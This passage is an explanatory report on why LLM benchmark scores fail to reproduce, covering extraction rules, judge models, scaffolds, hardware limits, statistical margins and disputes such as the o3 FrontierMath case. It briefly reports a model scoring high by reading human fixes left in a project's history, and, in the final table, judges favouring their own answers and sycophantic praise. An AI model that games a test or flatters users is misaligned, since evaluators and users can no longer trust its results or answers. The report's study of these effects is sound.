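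When a model writes out its reasoning, software has to find the final answer in the text, and the rule it uses can change the score. Verma scored one saved set of GSM8K answers with three different rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4 percent, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9 percent. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", often picked up intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.6 percent.

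Some answers don't fit any extraction rule. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compares two ways of scoring such answers on a benchmark of questions about images. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1 percent when the software assigned each unreadable answer to one of the options, and 52.2 percent when it treated them as unanswered. The choice made no difference for three models that always replied with a readable letter. Extraction is therefore a particular problem for rankings, because a rule that seems harmless when tested on a model that formats its answers consistently may understate or overstate the score of one that doesn't.

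A third policy is to leave unreadable answers out of the total. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that did this. Gemma-4 gave 1,000 answers, and the software could read only two of them. Both were correct, so the benchmark's code reported a score of 100 percent. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given 0.2 percent.

Some teams avoid having to extract an answer from the model's text by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D as the next token and taking the highest. Verma got 75.8 percent on MMLU this way and 77.2 percent by letting the model write its answer, which is reasonably close. But when the prompt used a chat template, the letter no longer came first in the model's reply, so the software compared probabilities at the wrong position. The score fell to 21.1 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

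### Using a second model as the grader

Many benchmarks accept free-form answers and use a second model to grade them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 graders by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning. Each grader was given the correct answers and graded the same 600 responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark of expert knowledge. On average, the graders were right 96.5 percent of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, because for 553 of the responses, a grade counted as right if it matched the one that at least 90 percent of the graders gave.

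Graders with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that accept a wrong answer rather than reject a right one. Switching the grading model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. If two graders differed by that much and each misgraded 3.5 percent of answers, their reported scores would differ by about 4 points.

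The grading model can also give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 decide which of two models had answered better on 500 prompts, then repeated the exercise with the same answers, the same model version and a temperature of zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts. A second team could therefore get nearly the same overall score but different verdicts on about a fifth of the prompts.

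Graders are often hosted models, so they change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted marks by up to 13 percent of the scale. Another grader became unavailable before the study was finished. Averaging repeated marks does not help, because it reduces random variation but not bias.

### Giving the model tools

Unlike a science question, a task from SWE-bench Verified requires tools. The model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix. A grader then runs the project's tests, some of which failed because of the bug and some of which passed before and should still pass. The grader is ordinary code, but its results can depend on the environment it runs in. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that, in the original SWE-bench, some tests could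 fail a correct fix because of the operating system or the version of Python.

The scaffold is the software that connects the model to the code. Epoch AI found that changing it moved the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gaps used to be wider. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a score of 33 percent for a DeepSeek model with Epoch AI's tools, compared with the 57.6 percent that DeepSeek had reported with another scaffold. Developers train their models with some scaffolds more than others. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and so failed the task regardless of what they knew about the bug.

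No scaffold is neutral. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model with the same simple scaffold, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what each model can do. Testing each model with its developer's own coding product comes closer to its best performance, but mixes the product's quality into the score. Either method is defensible as long as nobody compares scores from one with scores from the other.

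Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits on 12 February 2026 and then retested key models, according to the changelog in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Their performance improved "significantly". Epoch AI made all three changes at once, so their separate effects can't be determined. It numbered the new version 2.0.0 and removed older results from its default chart, which seems right because the upgrade had made it a different test.

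Epoch AI's documentation also shows that evaluations on the same benchmark can differ in which tasks they include and what the model can access. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out would change one published GPT-5 Mini score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent, though in theory it could change a score by as much as 3.2 points. Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the bug report, since that part contains the human fix. The Decoder reports that in another test that included this history, the model IQuest-Coder read the solutions there and outscored much larger competitors.

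### The size of the machine

The memory and processing power available to an AI agent can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic ran the experiment after its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of its tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded this amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it temporarily.

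Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Without limits, the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent of tasks. The drop in errors is almost as large as the rise in the score, but that doesn't establish that fewer crashes account for most of the rise.

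Results from the intermediate settings suggest that fewer crashes don't fully explain the higher score. With three times the recommended resources, errors were already down to 2.1 percent, but the score had risen by no more than chance could explain. Most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, yet the score rose by almost 4. Even if every task that stopped crashing at this stage had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise.

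Anthropic's explanation is that larger machines make new strategies possible. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models first install a standard set of data-science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which works on either machine. The resource limit can therefore affect which model scores higher, since a tight limit favors agents that use few resources and a loose one favors agents that make good use of what is available.

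The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, although it didn't measure this. The cause is probably that a busy endpoint responds more slowly, so an agent with a fixed time limit gets less done. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

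### The minimum record for a rerun

Published descriptions of a test rarely include all of its settings. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of eight benchmarks and could not recover 44 of the 72. Sometimes the documentation was also wrong. The paper for one benchmark specifies a temperature of 1, but the released code in effect always chose the most likely token. This discrepancy changed one model's score by 40 points. The record of a test's settings should therefore come from the files and logs of the actual run.

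| What to record | What happened when it differed |
|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model, including examples in order and the markers the template adds | Reordering five examples moved a score by 34 points; repairing a faulty template raised valid tool calls from 218 to about 1,000 |
| Model version, host, route to the host and dates of the run | GLM-4.6 scored from below 40 to about 80 percent depending on the host |
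| For a model the team runs itself: the serving program, its version and its settings | Up to 16.6 points between programs |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, stopping rule, and the share of answers cut off | From 0.08 to 93 percent on the same problems |
| Retries, and how the team counted failed requests | Part of the gap between hosts |
| The extraction rule, the treatment of unreadable answers, and the number of questions in the total | 36 points between extraction rules; 100 or 0.2 percent for the same 1,000 answers |
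| The grader: model, version and prompt, or the test suite and its operating system | A new version moved essay marks by up to 13 percent of the scale |
| The scaffold, its version and its tools | Up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, time limits, and network access | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Which tasks the team left out | Up to 3.2 points in theory for 16 of 500 tasks |
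| Every raw answer or transcript | Without them, nobody could have separated the effect of the extraction rule from that of the model |

For a hosted model, the second row will always be incomplete because the customer can't see which build produced the answers. This makes the raw answers in the last row more valuable. A second team can use them to redo the extraction, grading and totals without querying the model, even after the host has withdrawn it.

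## How close must a second result be to count as a reproduction?

Even a team with a complete record of the setup will rarely get exactly the same score. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites a survey of 513 attempts to reproduce a score in language technology, of which only 14 percent matched the original exactly. Some of the other attempts came much closer than others, so calling them all failures would make little sense. A second team needs a rule for how large a gap to accept, which depends first on how large a gap chance alone would produce.

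### Two sources of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. A model's score can then differ from its average over the whole pool because the draw contains unusually many easy or hard questions, or because the model is lucky or unlucky on the questions it gets.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. It is near 1 for some questions and near 0 for others. If there are n questions and the model answers each one K times, the standard errors, meaning the typical sizes of the two chance errors, are:

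- Choice of questions: √(variance of p ÷ n)
- Chance between runs: √(average of p(1 − p) ÷ (n × K))

More runs reduce only the random variation between runs. If the model is right on a single question with probability p, the variance between runs on that question is p(1 − p). This is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model is right half the time.

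The error bar most people publish is √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. For a single run, it estimates how much the score might change if both the questions and the run were different.

A reproduction uses the same questions as the original evaluation. If the setup is also the same, the model's probability p of answering a given question correctly is the same for both teams. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores equally, so the scores differ only because of chance variation between runs. If the teams ran the n questions K₁ and K₂ times, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √[(average of p(1 − p) over the questions) ÷ n × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂)].

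Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against ignoring the choice of questions, because people usually care about a model's general ability and not about the particular questions in a test. That is right for a claim that one model is better than another, but a reproduction only checks whether a published number was correct for the questions and setup used.

Both errors remain in a replication with new questions, and the usual error bar may be too small. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so one difficult passage may cause a model to get many questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

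Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem, because it can increase the variance between questions. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions for which p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance of p from 1/12 to 1/4. Scores on the same questions would agree better, but scores on new questions would vary more than if the team had kept the original temperature and averaged many runs.

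### A ten-point gap on GPQA-Diamond

In October 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 65 percent on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same 198 questions 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, plus or minus 3 points.

The usual formula gives Anthropic's score a standard error of 3.4 points. A 95 percent error bar extends about two standard errors each way, here from 58 to 72 percent. If Epoch AI's 3 points are one standard error, as in its charts, its 95 percent bar runs from 49 to 61 percent. The bars overlap, so a reader who used overlap as the test would conclude that Epoch AI had reproduced the score.

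Most of the width of Epoch AI's error bar, and probably of Anthropic's, comes from the choice of questions, which was the same for both and so can't explain the gap between their scores. Chance variation between runs still could. If we assume that Anthropic did a single run and that p(1 − p) averaged 0.10, where p is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 ÷ 198 × (1 + 1/16)), or about 2.3 points. The gap is more than four times as large.

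The result does not depend much on the assumptions. Even if the average of p(1 − p) were 0.25, its maximum, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and chance would produce a ten-point gap less than once in a hundred comparisons. If Anthropic averaged several runs, chance would produce such a gap even less often. The two teams almost certainly used different settings, which is also Epoch AI's explanation. Epoch AI could not tell which settings differed, because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature. By December 2025, however, it found that developers' scores on this benchmark matched independent runs.

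If the individual answers are available, readers can estimate the average of p(1 − p) from them instead of guessing it. Epoch AI publishes transcripts of its GPQA-Diamond runs with the mark for each answer, which show how often the mark on each question changed between runs. This gives a much more precise estimate than the variation in total score over a few runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual answers.

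### Setting a margin in advance

Under another common rule, a result counts as reproduced if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the scores. This rule is easier to pass when a team tests less. Miller compares two models on 198 questions, with assumed but plausible amounts of variation. If each model answers each question once, the true gap must be at least 13.2 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With ten answers per question, 7.5 points is enough.

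Epoch AI found no significant difference between prompts or temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, but that result does not rule out a real difference of 3 or 4 points between two prompts.

With enough runs, the rule fails the other way, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A careful team may then have to report that it failed to reproduce a score it matched to within a point.

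An equivalence margin avoids both problems. Before the rerun, the team decides what difference would be too small to matter, say 3 points. Afterwards it calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. If the whole interval is within 3 points of zero, the team has reproduced the score. If the whole interval is further away than that, it has not. In any other case the result is undecided, and the team needs more runs. The first two rows of this table are invented, and all three assume an average p(1 − p) of 0.10:

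| Comparison on 198 questions | Difference and 95% interval | Significant? | Verdict with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run by each team | 5 points (−1 to 11) | no | undecided |
| 50 runs by each team | 1 point (0.1 to 1.9) | yes | reproduced |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one run against 16 | 10 points (5.5 to 14.5) | yes | not reproduced |

The team can also use a margin to work out how many runs it needs. Under the same assumption, if the two setups are identical, each team needs about 12 runs for an 80 percent chance of showing that the scores agree within 3 points. If the developer did only one run, the second team cannot show this however many runs it does, because chance in that one run alone makes the interval extend 4.4 points each way. A developer that wants others to confirm its score should therefore do several runs itself.

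The team reproducing a result has to choose in advance how far apart the two scores can be. If it waits until it knows the gap, it can pick a margin that gives the verdict it wants. The right margin depends on how people will use the score. If a company adds safeguards to any model that scores above 60 percent, scores of 55 and 65 lead to different decisions. If the threshold is 30 percent, both scores lead to the same decision, so even a wide margin would be acceptable.

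### The score, the ranking or the conclusion

A second team may fail to match a score and still confirm the finding drawn from it. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes QRA++, a method that measures agreement on scores and on findings separately. For single scores, it uses the standard deviation as a share of the mean, corrected for small samples. For sets of scores, it uses the correlation between the original and the repeat. For findings, such as "system A beats system B", it uses the share that the repeat confirms. QRA++ measures how close two results are, but a team still has to decide how close they must be to count as a reproduction.

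The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are best at ranking models. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he cites the history of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts that when researchers built new ImageNet test sets in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Other researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. In the terms used here, both were replications that confirmed the rankings but not the scores.

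Hardt does not extend this claim to today's language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same data, whereas language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed data, so one may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found that language models' rankings agreed poorly across benchmarks, but agreed much better when every model first trained on the same data for the task. This extra training makes the comparison fairer, but the test no longer measures the models as released, and outsiders often can't retrain a hosted model. Hardt also notes that many benchmarks now rank models by combining scores from many tasks, and that adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally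 broken, though fixable.

Two teams may rank language models differently even on the same benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its rankings with those from HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four where the model had to write its answer in an exact format. HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not, which probably affected how models formatted their answers. The comparison covered only three models, so both figures are rough.

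*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits a ranking of eight open-weight models that Sarkar had produced. Each model read prompts and listed the rules and conditions in them, two to five times per prompt. The score was the overlap between a model's lists, meaning the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. To see how much the ranking depended on the choice of prompts, Sarkar drew 10,000 random samples from the prompts, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each sample.

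| Position | Model | Average overlap | Prompts | Samples in which it kept its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 0.96 | 3 | 68% |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 0.94 | 22 | 68% |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 0.80 | 19 | 48% |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 0.77 | 19 | 27% |
| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 0.76 | 20 | 47% |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 0.70 | 6 | 48% |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 0.58 | 20 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 0.39 | 18 | 99% |

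Only the bottom of the ranking is firm. The top is uncertain partly because the leading model completed just three prompts. Requiring each model to keep its exact position is also a strict test, since a model that moves from fourth to fifth may still be clearly better than the last two. Sarkar suggests dividing such a table into three groups: clearly reproducible, clearly not reproducible, and undetermined.

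Choices in the analysis also changed the results. Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one round and needed a rule for which round to keep. If the round with the larger time budget was kept, models gave identical lists every time for 27.6 percent of model-prompt combinations. If the earliest round was kept, the figure was 20.5 percent, and three models changed rank. In another part of the study, the documentation described a tolerance as relative to the average, but the code treated it as an absolute number of items. Depending on which is right, the results settled early in either 80 or 50 of 98 cases. A margin of "3 percent" would be similarly ambiguous unless the team says whether it means percentage points.

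Sarkar checked seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model held up. The assumption that the study could be run again failed because the host had withdrawn four of the eight models. This is one small study of an unusual task, so it can't show how often other rankings would fail. But it suggests that a second team should try to reproduce a conclusion the data support, such as which model is the least consistent, rather than the exact ranking. A rerun that swapped the third and fourth models would not contradict that conclusion.

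*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* notes that people often disagree about whether two sets of results support the same conclusion. The original team can reduce this disagreement by stating precisely what it concluded and what result would contradict it.

### Making consistency the score

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes variation between runs in its score, whereas most benchmarks treat it as noise to average away. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answers every prompt six times.

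For each prompt, the researchers calculate the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. This probability is 1 if all six are correct and 1/3 if five are, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four leave out the wrong answer. They multiply the probabilities for the four prompts to get the family's score. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores 96 percent by the ordinary method and 33 percent by this one.

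| Model | Correct on one try | At least one of four tries correct | All four tries correct | All 16 tries in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between the second and third columns of percentages is a better guide to repeatability than the family score, because a model that gets a prompt wrong every time is perfectly repeatable but scores zero. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model never got right, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. The gap is only 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, so nearly all of its mistakes recur on every try, but it is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

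These figures also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The family score is also less precise than ordinary accuracy. For GPT-6.2 Sol, its 95 percent interval is plus or minus 5.2 points, compared with 1.5 for a single try. Outsiders can rerun only 112 of the prompts, because the researchers keep the rest private to prevent contamination. To check a model's score, they would need the original results for those same 112 prompts, since a comparison with the published total would also reflect the difference in questions.

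## What happens when outsiders try to reproduce published results?

Outsiders who try to reproduce a published result often fail to get any score, because the original team's files are missing or do not run. If they do get a score, it may closely match the published one on a simple benchmark. Large gaps tend to appear where the original team used a different model version, scaffold or amount of computation.

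### Rerunning papers from 2024

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. All reported experiments with language models, and 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to supply complete, working materials, and the researchers got only five of those to run. They reproduced two of the five in part and the other three not at all. The sample is, if anything, slightly better documented than usual, because they chose the seven papers from the second conference for the badges ACM had awarded their materials.

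Missing materials caused most of the failures. Thirty-five of the 85 papers came with no code or data, and another 15 left out too much for anyone to reconstruct the experiment. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Of the 13 studies that looked complete but failed, six lacked necessary files, such as individual scripts. Three others had several faults, including dependence on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, which is the only problem here specific to hosted AI. The last four had problems such as poor instructions, conflicting software versions or code that did not run.

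In the five studies that ran, models translated code between programming languages (Pan and colleagues), summarised code (Ahmed and colleagues), wrote text-search patterns called regular expressions (Siddiq and colleagues), looked for security flaws (Zhou and colleagues), and turned log messages into structured data (Xiao and colleagues). Angermeir and colleagues ran each study 30 times, but stopped Pan's, which cost about $30 a run, after 15. They then estimated the range that would hold 95 percent of runs, and counted a published value as reproducible if it fell inside.

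| Study | Published values inside the range | Example | Published | Range in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | none of 2 | correct translations from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Ahmed | none | score for Java summaries | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
| Siddiq | 5 of 26 | expressions equivalent to the right one | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% |
| Zhou | about two-thirds | precision with one prompt | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
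| Xiao | 25 of 32 | grouping accuracy on one set of logs | 0.968 | 0.971–0.990 |

Chance can't explain the gap for Pan's study, since even the best of the 15 reruns translated only 56 percent of the Python programs correctly. Pan's paper specified GPT-4 without a version and did not include a ready-made environment for running the translated programs. Angermeir and colleagues had to choose the version and build the environment themselves, and either could account for some of the gap. They wanted the attempt to be independent, so they did not ask the original authors for help, and the cause is still unknown.

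Rerunning Ahmed's study changed its conclusion as well as its scores. The study had proposed adding several kinds of information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java but produced worse summaries of Python and PHP code than a simpler method. Most of Siddiq's numbers did not reproduce either, but the trends did, such as a higher success rate when the model gets more attempts. Angermeir and colleagues used a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to rerun both studies, whereas Siddiq's team had used one from June 2023. The differences in these two reruns may therefore reflect a change in the model more than a fault in the papers.

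The two partial successes also need careful interpretation. Precision in Zhou's study ranged from 50 to 82 percent across the reruns, so almost any plausible published value would have passed, but Xiao's study lost a point for a value only 0.003 outside a very narrow range. With a margin fixed in advance, most of Xiao's misses would probably count as reproduced and Zhou's precision as undecided.

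ACM's badges predicted little. The "Reusable" badge means that reviewers found a paper's materials complete, documented and in working order. About a year later, half of the papers with that badge fell short: four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not work and one lacked adequate instructions. Most of the materials Angermeir and colleagues reviewed had not changed since the conferences. Code can stop working when other software changes, but files rarely go missing from an untouched archive, so the reviewers probably overlooked some of these gaps. The badge does not certify that a paper's results can be reproduced. Of the five studies that ran, three had the badge. One of those three was partially reproduced, as was one of the two without the badge.

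Outsiders have had similar trouble in computer security. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI in security from 2013 to 2022. Only 298 came with materials. The team got 46 percent of these to run, and 20 percent of the code repositories it tested gave the published results. Most of those papers predate today's language models. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) covers 18 newer papers that use language models or agents to confirm software vulnerabilities. The code for 10 of them ran, either as provided or after repairs to the software environment alone. That count required only that the code finish, not that it give the published numbers.

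Angermeir and colleagues could not test OpenAI's promise that a model with a fixed version stays the same, because too few of the papers had specified a version. An outsider can check for changes by running the same questions every day. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the blogger NinjaHawk (2026) did this with 78 questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly only some of the time. Accuracy was 58.4 percent in the first ten days, 59.2 in the next ten and 57.1 in the last. Each change has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the test could have missed a real shift of two or three points. Such a shift would be much smaller on a whole benchmark, since the model was always right or always wrong on about 97 percent of the 2,336 questions that NinjaHawk screened. The test covered one model for one month, so it doesn't show whether the models of 2024 stayed the same.

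### Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond

A developer's benchmark score should be easier to check than a research paper. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
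| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Published scores were higher than Epoch AI's in six of the eight comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. In the other seven comparisons, the developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average, and six of the seven were higher than Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of bias, and any bias would be small.

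Epoch AI's test was lenient. A gap of about 4 to 6 points would have passed, because the standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The gaps themselves, all under 3 points, are better evidence of agreement than the test. But the comparison covers only one model per developer, so it leaves out cases like the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

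Gaps on other benchmarks can be much larger. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists several on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The developer's score and the score on a public leaderboard differ by about 18.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and about 22 for Qwen2.5-72B. Meta's score for the Llama model came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the leaderboard used its own conventions. *Rollout Cards* includes these cases because the scores disagreed, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

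It would be hard to find out how often outsiders' scores differ from developers' scores, because few models have both. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) counts 401 models with a reported result on MMLU-Pro, and only 12 of them have one from the developer and one from somebody else. Developers also reuse each other's numbers, so a score that nobody has reproduced can end up in several comparisons. In *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, 22 reports took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, and only eight reran the competitors under one setup.

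### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A well-known dispute over a developer's score began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly private mathematics problems. Other models had solved about 2 percent. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own result of around 10 percent.

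The two scores came from different models. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, that the released o3 was not the model it had shown in December. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

The amount of computation probably differed as well. At the announcement, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the 25 percent to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use an unusually large amount of computation on each problem. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch AI later found.

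Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives two more possible causes. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, and it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The different problem set is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the later set contains all the earlier problems, a model that solved a quarter of the 180 would score at least 15 percent on the 290, even if it failed every added problem.

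ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 itself, so a change of tester doesn't explain the difference in scores. On its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the December preview scored 76 percent with limited computation and 88 percent with far more. The released model scored 41 and 53 percent at two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The settings differed between the two versions, so some of the gap may come from the amount of computation rather than the model. Still, the results make it quite believable that OpenAI's 25 percent was correct for the system it tested, and that customers got a weaker one. Outsiders could not check the 25 percent without access to the preview.

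A similar gap had appeared with the smaller o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32 percent with Epoch AI's score of 11 percent. Epoch AI again suggested that differences in the scaffold, the amount of computation and the set of problems may explain the gap, but said it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

OpenAI's role in the benchmark made the dispute worse. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known this. OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't show that it trained on them. However, a third laboratory could not settle the dispute, because Epoch AI may not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

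Epoch AI's own scores have changed too. In November 2025 it raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out, and it reran a selection of recent models. Two months later it corrected several models' scores after finding a fault in its grader and another in the wording of a problem. An independent score depends on its own setup and can have its own errors, so a disagreement does not by itself show that the developer is wrong.

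The same confusion returned in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when Astra had a particularly powerful scaffold, but measured 63 percent with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI also kept changing other numbers in its announcement after publishing it, so anyone trying to reproduce them would need to specify which version they were using. For example, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

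### Testing old findings on new models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, asked how long published findings about language models stay true. They took 50 widely cited findings and ran the same setup for each on 20 models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date and used it to estimate the effect on 30 September 2026.

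The relative effect is that value divided by the effect in the original paper. It is 1 if the effect is as strong as it was and 0 if it has disappeared. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55 percent of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, so this finding would expire once the trend fell to 11 percent. Recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do.

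| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters; overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | judges preferring longer answers; susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | judges favouring their own answers; praise that follows the user's preference |

The verdicts depend on the trend line, so a finding can count as expired while the effect is still strong in some models. They also depend on whether Queen and Zou rebuilt each test faithfully, which is why the study includes reproduction checks. If a rebuilt test no longer shows an effect, the models may have improved, or the new test may differ from the old one. Running the rebuilt test on the original model, or one close to it, helps separate these explanations by showing whether the published effect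 comes back. The 20 newer models can't provide that check for a finding like Walters and Wilder's, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, which is older than all of them.

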